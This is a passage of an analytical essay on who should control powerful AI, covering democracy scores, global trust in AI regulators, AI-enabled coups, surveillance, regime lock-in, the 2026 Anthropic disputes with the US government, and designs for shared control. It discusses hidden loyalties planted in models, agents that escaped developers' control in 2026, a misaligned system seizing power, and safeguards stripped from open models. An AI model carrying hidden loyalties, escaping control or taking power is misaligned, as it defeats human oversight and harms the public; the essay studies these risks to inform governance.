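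The scores depend on the judgement of experts, and usually five or more rate each indicator independently. Some right-wing critics dismiss V-Dem as "Soros-funded" because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders, alongside the World Bank and the European Commission, as KTVZ reports. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators offer a more useful criticism. They stand by the data, but wrote in the same report that some of its language is inflated and that the boundaries between its classes of regime are arbitrary. They still called the American decline the big story of the year.

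Most of the decline came from weaker checks on the president and less freedom for the press. The press and the institutions that check the president would have to discover and stop any misuse of AI by an American government. V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score includes no new information about how they are run. In November 2026 the president's party lost both houses of Congress, which suggests that American voters can still take power from those who hold it.

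Countries can also recover. Nord and colleagues report that governments or voters have reversed roughly 70% of recent declines in democracy. Suppose an actor still has a 2% chance each year of turning bad, but people then have a 10% chance each year of removing or reforming it. Confidence that the actor is good after 20 years is then about 84% instead of 64%. This is a strong argument for preferring an actor that others can remove, provided that its AI doesn't take away their ability to remove it.

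### Whom people trust

People outside the United States and China have a stake in the race but little influence over it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. People might answer differently if asked who should own a superintelligence. The interviews outside the United States also predate the incidents of 2026. They took place between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

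Trust varied widely around these medians. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while people in 14 other countries, including most of the European ones, broadly distrusted it. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, but only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese people trusted it. It is therefore too simple to say that the whole world would prefer an American victory, or that it regards the two powers as equally bad.

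Trust also closely tracks how people feel about a country in general. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. A few months after a Republican became US president, 54% of Republicans trusted their own country, compared with 36% of Democrats. Few of these people can have formed their views by studying each government's record on AI, so the survey is poor evidence of which government is trustworthy.

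It is much better evidence of whose leadership others would accept. The EU was the most trusted regulator, but it is not a likely winner because none of the very best models is European. People also tended to trust their own government, with a median of 55% and a range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, according to Pew Research Center. If most people think their own side is fit to be in charge, the rivals would not all accept the same answer about who the good actors are, even if there is a correct one.

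### Does it matter who builds it?

People who favour a democratic lead can reply that we know something about each side's character, even if we can't be certain. Even after its fall, the American score is 0.53 above the Chinese one, with a margin of error of about 0.05. American judges can rule against the president, and newspapers can publish what he would rather hide. An engineer who thinks her company is endangering the public can resign and say so, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. A Chinese engineer who publicly opposed a project favoured by the party leadership would run a much greater risk.

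They can also point to American restraint from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union. That is real evidence about how a democracy behaves with a large advantage, although the United States had few bombs for most of that time, had already used two on Japanese cities, and would still have needed to fight an enormous land war.

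The reply shows that an observer can judge one actor to be better than another, but it is harder to judge whether either is good enough. If somebody is certain to build superintelligence, an observer who is 64% confident in one country and 20% confident in another should prefer the first. If nobody has to build it, she must decide whether 64% is enough, and a 36% chance of putting permanent power in the wrong hands is a very large risk.

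MIRI replies that this comparison misses the point. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online material for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builder wants. Scientists understood the Chernobyl reactor, and its operators had a safety manual, though they neglected it. AI developers have neither that understanding nor a manual. On this view, the builder's kindness makes no difference, because an AI doesn't automatically acquire its builder's values.

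Having a good actor in charge of an AI matters less when the AI is less likely to be controllable. Suppose a good outcome requires both a controllable AI and a good actor. If the chance that the AI is controllable is 90%, raising confidence in the actor from 64% to 96% improves the chance of a good outcome by 29 percentage points. If the chance of control is 10%, the same increase adds only 3 points. The authors think the chance of control is close to zero with present methods. If they are right, the choice between Washington and Beijing hardly matters.

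Other researchers put it much higher, and the evidence doesn't settle the question. Developers regained control of the agents that escaped in 2026, but those agents were far weaker than a superintelligence, so the failures and the recoveries are both weak evidence of how one would behave.

The developer's character could also affect the chance of keeping AI under control. A developer that cares about outsiders should be more willing to stop when its own tests go badly, or to let someone more careful go first. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI itself would have to decide which rivals qualified, and it has not yet stopped competing with any.

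## How could concentrated control of AI entrench abuse?

A bad ruler with very powerful AI could be worse than any dictator of the past, because he would depend on far fewer people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to police, tax and spy on a country, and any of these people can refuse an order, do the job badly or talk to a journalist. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to depose Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

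AI that did these people's jobs would remove that check. Suppose a plot to seize power needs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance falls to 5%.

Repression requires both information and force, and AI has advanced much further with information than with force. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million, and had many more informers. In October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and the local officials who had assembled armed forces to stop them held those forces back.

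Watching people has become far cheaper since then. Suppose a government wanted to read 1,000 words of private messages a day from each of 300 million people. At four minutes per person, it would need 2.5 million readers working eight-hour days. A small language model costing 10 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) could read the same messages for about $40,000 a day. The model would make many mistakes, but the police would have to check only the messages it marked as suspicious. Robots that could replace the armed men in Leipzig still don't exist.

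### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

| Route | Who could use it | Safeguards they propose |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A head of government or senior military officers | Rules that government and military AI must obey the law and not serve one person |
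| Hidden loyalties | Executives or a few senior staff at an AI company | Audits of AI systems, and several independent suppliers for critical ones |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Company executives, or officials who control an AI project | Sharing the best systems with several institutions, and closer oversight of AI projects |

A leader could acquire loyal AI gradually and for ordinary reasons, since drones may be cheaper than soldiers and software cheaper than clerks. Each replacement would leave one fewer person who could refuse an order. An officer planning a coup might not need to automate the whole army, because small forces have taken capitals before while the rest of the army waited to see who would win.

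Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier should. Generals may object that a machine that can refuse orders could fail in battle. The AI would also have to recognise a coup, which is hard because an order to clear a public square might be the start of one or a normal response to a riot. A rule that certain orders need approval from several people would be easier to apply, though it would slow the army down.

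An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while favouring one person or group. The danger would grow if governments and armies bought such a system, or if it helped to build its successors and passed the loyalty on. Ordinary tests might miss the loyalty, because nobody can test every situation. Auditors therefore need to know how the developer trained the system as well as how it behaves. Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk only if they are independent of one another.

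Exclusive access to the most capable AI could give a small group the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers. The group could gain influence over institutions before it used any force. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving other institutions access to the same systems, so that a legislature's investigators, for example, have AI as good as that of the people they investigate.

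*AI-Enabled Coups* mostly concerns people who keep control of their AI, but they might lose that control. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the report argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it enormously and could hardly use people to keep it in check. A badly aligned system could then take power for itself. That risk should deter a cautious plotter, but those most likely to try may be the most confident in their AI.

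Better methods of control would remove this deterrent. *Extreme power concentration*, another LessWrong post, optimistically assumes that researchers have learned to make AI reliably do what its operators want. It warns that the operators could then no longer need most other people, and that the resulting states could be more stable and more totalitarian than any before. Research that makes AI obedient therefore reduces the risk of losing control but can increase the risk of a coup, unless developers also decide whose orders the AI should refuse.

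### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government concerns facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local police had bought. One city's police in Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

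Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or about 0.7 contracts compared with an average of 1.7. Prefectures with more unrest might differ in other ways, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict. The effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

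Whether the technology reduced unrest is harder to establish, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied periods when the weather favoured unrest. In prefectures where police had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals. This last result makes it less likely that places with more facial recognition were simply better governed.

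The estimates have weaknesses. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result for facial recognition alone narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, although it passes in some other versions. In average weather, prefectures with more of both technologies had more unrest, and the reduction appears only when the weather favours unrest somewhat more than usual. Police may have bought the most technology where unrest was already growing. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Censors might also hide unrest in places with the most surveillance, but Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less politically sensitive kinds of incident.

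Their findings on police jobs are more relevant to the idea that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. The government still needed police to make arrests, but fewer of them on patrol.

Repression also helped the companies that supplied the technology for it. Within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including some for commercial customers. Companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Surveillance contracts can therefore fund better AI, which makes further surveillance more effective. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its progress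 in AI. They note that the cycle could break down if, for instance, entrepreneurs feared the state would seize their companies.

### The same tools in democracies

Democracies use much of the same surveillance technology as autocracies. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries in 2019, including 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more of it, so these figures are poor evidence of who abuses it. Democracies and autocracies differ more in what happens when the police go too far than in which technology they use.

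In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, had been Christmas shopping in Cardiff when he came near the cameras. The police rewrote their rules and kept using the technology.

A 2022 New Orleans law restricted police use of facial recognition. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that officers had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for two years, apparently in breach of the restrictions. The police chief had suspended the alerts that April. Outsiders exposed and challenged the police in both cities, but only after the surveillance had begun. Their success also depended on the police caring what judges and newspapers said.

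Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, complained ahead of the 2026 edition's launch that people pay too little attention to how politicians might use AI to strengthen their hold on power against their opponents, and to how companies could use it to preserve a monopoly (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). A governing party with much better AI than its rivals could keep winning elections without using the police or banning anyone, for example by finding out which voters it could persuade and which opponents it could discredit.

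### Why it might last

Dictatorships have usually ended or softened because the ruler's own side turned on him, because he died and his successors changed course, or because of pressure from abroad. AI could weaken all of these.

The most immediate effect would come from automated enforcement. A dictator's police sometimes change sides when they think he is about to fall, which makes his fall more likely. Machines built to obey him would keep doing so. They could also monitor the few humans he still needed and detect the kind of plots that palace guards and generals have often carried out successfully.

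A ruler's death has mattered mostly because it lets a regime change direction. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime usually survived. But Stalin's successors released most of the prisoners in his labour camps, and Mao's opened China's economy. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a regime with AGI could avoid this kind of change. It could preserve AI systems that understood the founder's wishes, keep copies in case one failed, and have them enforce those wishes after his death. This would work only if the founder were willing to bind his heirs and they were unable to alter the systems.

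Foreign countries can defeat a dictatorship in war, shelter its exiles, or show its people a better life. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that a totalitarian world government would last longer than earlier regimes because there would be no foreign countries to do these things. A country that used AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage might get the same protection without governing the world directly.

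A regime that solved only one of these problems would still be likely to fall eventually. Suppose that each year it has a 2% chance of falling to its own people or officials, a 1% chance of changing after a succession, and a 1% chance of giving way to outside pressure. Its chance of lasting 50 years is 13%. If AI removes the risk from its own people and officials, that rises to 36%, and if AI also removes the risk from succession, it rises to 61%. To reach 95%, AI would have to cut the combined risk to about 0.1% a year. These rates are invented, but they suggest that good surveillance alone wouldn't make a dictatorship permanent, and that a foreign rival strong enough to survive would still matter a great deal.

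### What would stand in the way

At the end of 2026, a coup of this kind would face serious obstacles, beginning with competition. Exclusive access lasts only as long as a developer's lead, which is usually months. If one company's chief executive tried to take over the government, the government could turn to another company for AI nearly as good. Competition protects less well against a head of government, who might be able to take control of every AI company in the country. It would also fail if AI began improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months was enough to seize power.

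Secrets are hard to keep in companies with thousands of employees, and outside evaluators are beginning to work inside some of them. An executive who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into a model would have to deceive or recruit these people. But as AI does more of the research, fewer employees will know what is in a model. The best time to set up audits is therefore while many people still understand the work and can tell auditors what to look for.

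Courts can forbid an abuse, but they rely on other people to carry out their orders. In a heavily automated government, a ruling against the president might have no effect unless the AI systems put the law above his instructions. If they did, they could be more reliable than the Alpha unit, because every copy would refuse an illegal order. They would also be more fragile in one respect, because a single change to a model's training could make every copy obey such an order, while soldiers each decide for themselves.

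Physical power may be the biggest obstacle to a coup that relies on AI. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trams and cut off the electricity. He gave up within five days. Someone attempting a coup today might replace many of the civil servants with AI, but would still need people to run the power stations, repair the data centres and occupy the streets.

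Building enough robots to replace soldiers would take years, although AI might shorten that time by designing better robots and factories. A plotter might win without robots. If he could convince soldiers that everyone else had already accepted him, they might go along even though together they could still stop him. AI that was very good at persuasion, or at cutting off communications, could help him do this long before it could do soldiers' physical work.

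### Arming the weak or empowering the few

The most direct answer to concentrated power is to give more people powerful AI, but some of those people will be dangerous. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists three kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors could use AI to cause destructive chaos, strong actors could use it to concentrate power, and anyone could lose control of it. Spreading the technology gives weak actors more access to it, while restricting it leaves strong actors with less competition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* likewise concludes that many of the risks require "seemingly contradictory approaches".

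The conflict is clearest for open models, which anyone can download. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says that these models help safety researchers, including his own group, and are politically good because they spread power. But users can remove the safeguards. He told the US Senate that stripping them from Meta's Llama 2 had taken little effort and only a few hundred dollars (Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model once other people have copies, so a developer can't undo the release if it discovers a danger later.

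Open models may also help destructive people more than they help balance power. If one person in a million would use AI to start an epidemic, a model with ten million users would have about ten such users, and one could be enough. But a dissident who runs the model on one computer can't match a government that runs it on 100,000 chips. Supporters of open models can reply that nobody can cut the dissident off from a model she has downloaded, and that independent researchers can examine it for hidden loyalties. Both are good reasons to publish models that are useful but not very dangerous.

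A developer can also share the use of a model without handing over copies. A court, an opposition party or a newspaper could have supervised access to a system as good as the government's, while the developer blocked requests for help with a biological weapon. These institutions mostly need help with tasks such as searching documents, checking budgets and finding security flaws in their own computers, which are much less dangerous than designing a virus. Supervised access would considerably ease the conflict between sharing AI and preventing its misuse, but the developer could still withdraw access or spy on what users asked.

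Bengio wants several laboratories of similar ability, partly so that no single closed system gets far ahead. He told the Senate that a regulator, not a company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful model was safe to publish. He also proposed an off-switch for the regulator to use on unsafe systems. Such a switch could stop a reckless company or an AI that had escaped its developer's control, but a president who controlled the regulator could use it to turn off everyone's AI except his own.

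## Who should control the most powerful systems?

American companies own the most powerful AI systems, but Congress has never settled who decides how people may use them. Anthropic and the US government fought over this twice in 2026. In February the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions, and in June the government ordered Anthropic to keep its best models from foreigners.

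### What the Pentagon wanted

By Anthropic's account, Claude was the first leading model on the US government's classified networks, where the armed forces used it to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never covered the mass surveillance of Americans, or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon then demanded that the contracts allow "any lawful use". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused both uses, for different reasons. He thought even lawful surveillance could damage democracy, because American law lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to the weapons mainly because he thought current models weren't reliable enough,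 and he offered to help improve them.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that no company would dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. He had a point, because Americans elect their president but not Amodei. Anthropic agreed that the military should make such decisions, and said its exceptions concerned only broad kinds of use. That distinction is hard to maintain. Amodei wrote that his company had never objected to a particular operation, but a court later relied on evidence that Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

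On 3 March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic from the Pentagon's contracts as a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so its refusal to remove the safeguards is fairly good evidence that it meant what it said. But one company's refusal can't prevent a use that a competitor will allow, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against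 Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether it was lawful. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company it called a potential saboteur, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law doesn't require hostile intent, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront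 enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The exclusion therefore remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

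The majority's reading also weakens one safeguard against coups, AI that refuses illegal orders, because the Pentagon could exclude a developer for building such AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the same reasoning could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with military plans.

### Switched off in an evening

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and goes only to selected customers. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it cut off every customer.

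Officials feared that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards and could use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it said the order gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little way to judge who was right.

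The legal basis was new. Since 2009, the department had issued three opinions saying that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

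Anthropic and the government negotiated a settlement. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Critics called the government's way of choosing whom to trust unfair and opaque. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to work with it on security for future models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

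If officials discover a truly dangerous model, they will need to act this quickly. But a president could use the same power to punish a critic or help a favoured company. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Foreign customers had no say. The order also did not address the danger of AI improving itself, since Anthropic's American staff could still use the models to develop their successors.

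Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent procedure. Such a law would settle only one of several questions about control.

### Five designs

In the table below, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The entries for the first two designs assume American institutions.

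| Design | Who owns computers and weights | Who authorises training and use | Who can veto | Who audits | How to remove a captured member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed companies | Private companies | The company, under a public licence | A regulator | The regulator and outside evaluators | Withdraw its licence |
| National project | The state or its contractors | The president or an agency | Congress, through the budget | Congress and government inspectors | Voters or Congress remove the president |
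| Bengio's network | Non-profit laboratories, perhaps sharing computers | Each laboratory, under common rules | Not specified | Presumably an umbrella body | Not specified |
| International project | The organisation | A council of member states | Depends on the voting rules | Inspectors chosen by the council | Other members vote to expel it |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Mostly an international body | The international body | A large minority of members | The body and its members | Cut its access, switch off its chips, then use force |

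Licensing is the option closest to present practice, and Amodei's proposed federal law is one version of it. But a company that loses its licence still has the model's weights, so the regulator would need the power to seal or seize the computers as well as to forbid their use.

A national project could protect against foreign spies better than companies do, and it wouldn't have to please investors. Rival American developers could also stop racing one another. But the president would control both the AI and most of the people supposed to supervise it.

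Bengio wants his non-profit laboratories to depend mostly on public money without belonging to any government. An umbrella body would coordinate them and set safety standards, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. He rejects commercial ownership partly because an AI that can't act by itself is safer but sells less well. He is also wary of government money, because a government might want to use the laboratories against foreign rivals or domestic opponents, so he wants several democracies to negotiate the funding together. But he gives no procedure for expelling a laboratory that its own government has taken over, and an expelled laboratory would still have its model weights.

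CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a common template for a single international AI project. Each member state has one vote on its council, and two-thirds of the members can expel one that breaks its obligations. CERN publishes its results, but nobody should publish the weights of a dangerous AI model. CERN also does no military work, whereas almost any powerful AI model has military uses.

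Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, may be a better precedent because its technology was valuable to businesses and armies. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, so nothing could pass without its consent. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member to 40%.

Multi-sovereign deterrence combines an international project with MAIM, the strategy of deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few sites far from cities, develop models there and monitor their use. It could punish a member by restricting that member's access to the body's best models and, in serious cases, to computing power. Members could also restrain the body, since a minority of perhaps 30% could switch off its computers and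 states with missiles could destroy a site as a last resort. The body's executive would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority.

### Depending less on virtue

The political theorist Daniel Deudney and his co-author Singh draw on republican constitutionalism, the tradition of designing a government on the assumption that bad people will sometimes run it. They would limit power so that less depends on the virtue of whoever holds it. As James Madison wrote in 1788, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." The American constitution, for example, makes the president commander of the army but leaves its funding to Congress.

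The same person shouldn't own an AI model's weights, authorise their use and appoint the auditors. A national project that gave the president all these powers would be dangerous even under a good president, because a worse one could inherit them. Congress could reduce the danger by splitting the digital keys needed to run the model among two agencies and a court, or by requiring a judge's approval for any use against Americans.

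Licensing starts with some separation of power between company and government, since Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and the government could suspend Anthropic's models. In both disputes, however, the president's appointees had a great deal of freedom to reward and punish. A statute could leave suspensions to an independent commission and require a court to review them within days.

In an international design, much depends on how many members it takes to stop a project. Suppose there are 20 members. Each has a 50% chance of recognising that a dangerous project is dangerous, and a 10% chance of wrongly voting to stop a safe one. If they judge independently, these are the results:

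| Votes needed to stop a project | Chance of stopping a dangerous one | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 88% |
| 6 | 98% | 1% |
| 11 | 41% | Almost 0% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

A threshold of 30%, or six votes, to switch off the computers works far better here than a single veto or a majority. But states don't judge independently. Six allies could threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute, and a superpower might bribe or frighten 15 members into keeping a dangerous project going. A higher threshold would make blackmail harder but also make a dangerous project easier to protect.

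Madison also warned against "parchment barriers", meaning limits that exist only on paper. A president or an international executive with control of the weights might ignore a vote to stop. The switches therefore have to work without that person's cooperation, which requires secure chips that engineers are still developing. Even then, the switches wouldn't stop a copy of the model running on ordinary computers elsewhere. The threat of missiles is harder to ignore, but it works only if the sites remain easy to destroy, and a member might attack one in a quarrel unrelated to AI.

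### One dominant holder or several

Several holders of powerful AI can restrain one another only if none can quickly overpower the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this problem for AI systems that act on their own and seek power. In their example, each system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system dominates, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. With many systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might survive by joining coalitions, as small states do. The two philosophers tentatively prefer several systems, but concede that prolonged fighting between them could kill human bystanders.

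In their simplest model, the outcome depends on three lengths of time. A is how long the first system needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. D is how long the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L is how much later the rival starts. The first system wins if A is less than L + D.

To stop the first system from becoming dominant, a rival must catch up and defend itself in less time than an attack takes. Suppose that on average an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the rival is 15 days behind. Allowing for some uncertainty about each figure, the first system has only a 0.3% chance of becoming dominant. If an attack instead takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the first system is almost certain to become dominant.

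The same inequality can apply to laboratories or states that use AI to disarm one another. American companies are often a few months apart, so the runner-up would be a poor safeguard against a leader that could prepare an attack in weeks. Bengio's laboratories would share their discoveries, which should keep the gap between them, L, close to zero. They could then restrain one another as long as preparing a defence took less time than preparing an attack.

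Sharing control also adds risk. If all the laboratories use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, they may all lose control of their systems together. Even if their failures are independent, having more laboratories makes at least one failure more likely. If each has a 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of five does is 23%. Five laboratories are safer than one only if the others can contain about four-fifths of these failures.

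That seems a demanding standard when nobody has shown that one AI can reliably contain another. A single project could also spend more on safety if it had no competitors, but if it failed, nobody else would have comparable AI to respond with. Spreading the project across several sites would protect it against fire or sabotage, but not against a flaw in a model that they all ran. The off-switches in the multi-sovereign design would help if members noticed the problem before the model had copied itself elsewhere.

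### People outside the room

The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's population. An agreement between them could prevent a war over AI but would give everyone else no say in how the two countries used it. An American national project would have even less claim to govern foreigners, and Congress could license companies without considering their customers in Kenya or Brazil.

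Bengio would link his umbrella body to a global institution such as the United Nations, partly to stop power from concentrating in a few rich countries. But only democracies would run the laboratories, so people under other governments would have to trust a group that excluded them. CERN's rule of one vote per country looks fairer, but applied worldwide it would give a person in Iceland thousands of times the voting weight of a person in India.

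The multi-sovereign design would adjust each country's share of computing power to reflect population and need. On population alone, India would get about 18% and the United States about 4%, which no American president is likely to accept. Intelsat, which eventually had more than 100 members, avoided this problem by starting with American dominance and reducing it as more countries joined. An AI project on the same model would probably be easier to start than one with equal votes, but other countries would have to trust the United States to give up its majority later, when the AI might be powerful enough to let it refuse.

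### The Baruch Plan

Licensing can slow the race between companies in one country, and a national project can end it. Neither slows a foreign rival, and a national project might provoke one. Bengio's network would not slow countries outside it either, although its ban on seeking dominance might make it less alarming to them. An international project could slow the race much more, but only if the main rivals joined, and the failed American attempt to put atomic energy under international ownership shows how hard that is to arrange.

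In March 1946, a group of American advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone couldn't prevent countries from building atomic bombs, because peaceful and military work used much of the same equipment. They proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants itself. Any country found operating such a plant would then clearly be breaking the rules.

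Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban and destroy the bombs, then negotiate over controls, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

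It isn't clear that either government would have kept such a bargain. Stalin had already ordered a bomb, and the Americans tested two in the Pacific during the talks. But even a sincere Soviet leader had reason to hesitate, because he would have had to open his mines and factories to an authority whose members mostly sided with Washington, while the United States kept its bombs until the end of the process. China would face much the same choice if it had to surrender its AI chips to an international project while American companies were still ahead.

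A company that hands over its model weights can keep a copy, a problem Baruch didn't face with bombs. An international project should therefore collect the computers first, since inspectors can count them and a model is of limited use without them. Each side could deliver its chips in stages, so that neither had to give up everything before the other did.

The parties also have to believe that sharing is better than trying to win. Confidence in victory makes a bargain harder, even if only one side's confidence is justified. Suppose the United States and China each think they have a 70% chance of winning the race, and that the winner takes everything. Each will want at least 70% of the benefits of a joint project, and they can't both have that. If they both also think that a race has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe that the joint project would avoid, racing is worth only 49% of the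 benefits to each of them, and an agreement becomes possible.

### Calling a convention

In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a global convention at which countries would negotiate how to govern an intelligence explosion. One attraction is that governments can prepare for a meeting without first agreeing on who should own the computers. The San Francisco conference of 1945, where delegates from 50 countries finished the United Nations Charter in two months, is a good precedent.

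Timing would be the main difficulty. Leaders who still think of superintelligence as science fiction won't make sacrifices to control it, but leaders who think they are about to win may see no reason to attend a convention. If AI were already making research ten times faster, two months of talks would allow as much progress as 20 months at the old pace. Developers would have to stop work while the delegates met, and countries would need to agree well in advance on that pause and on what event should trigger the convention.

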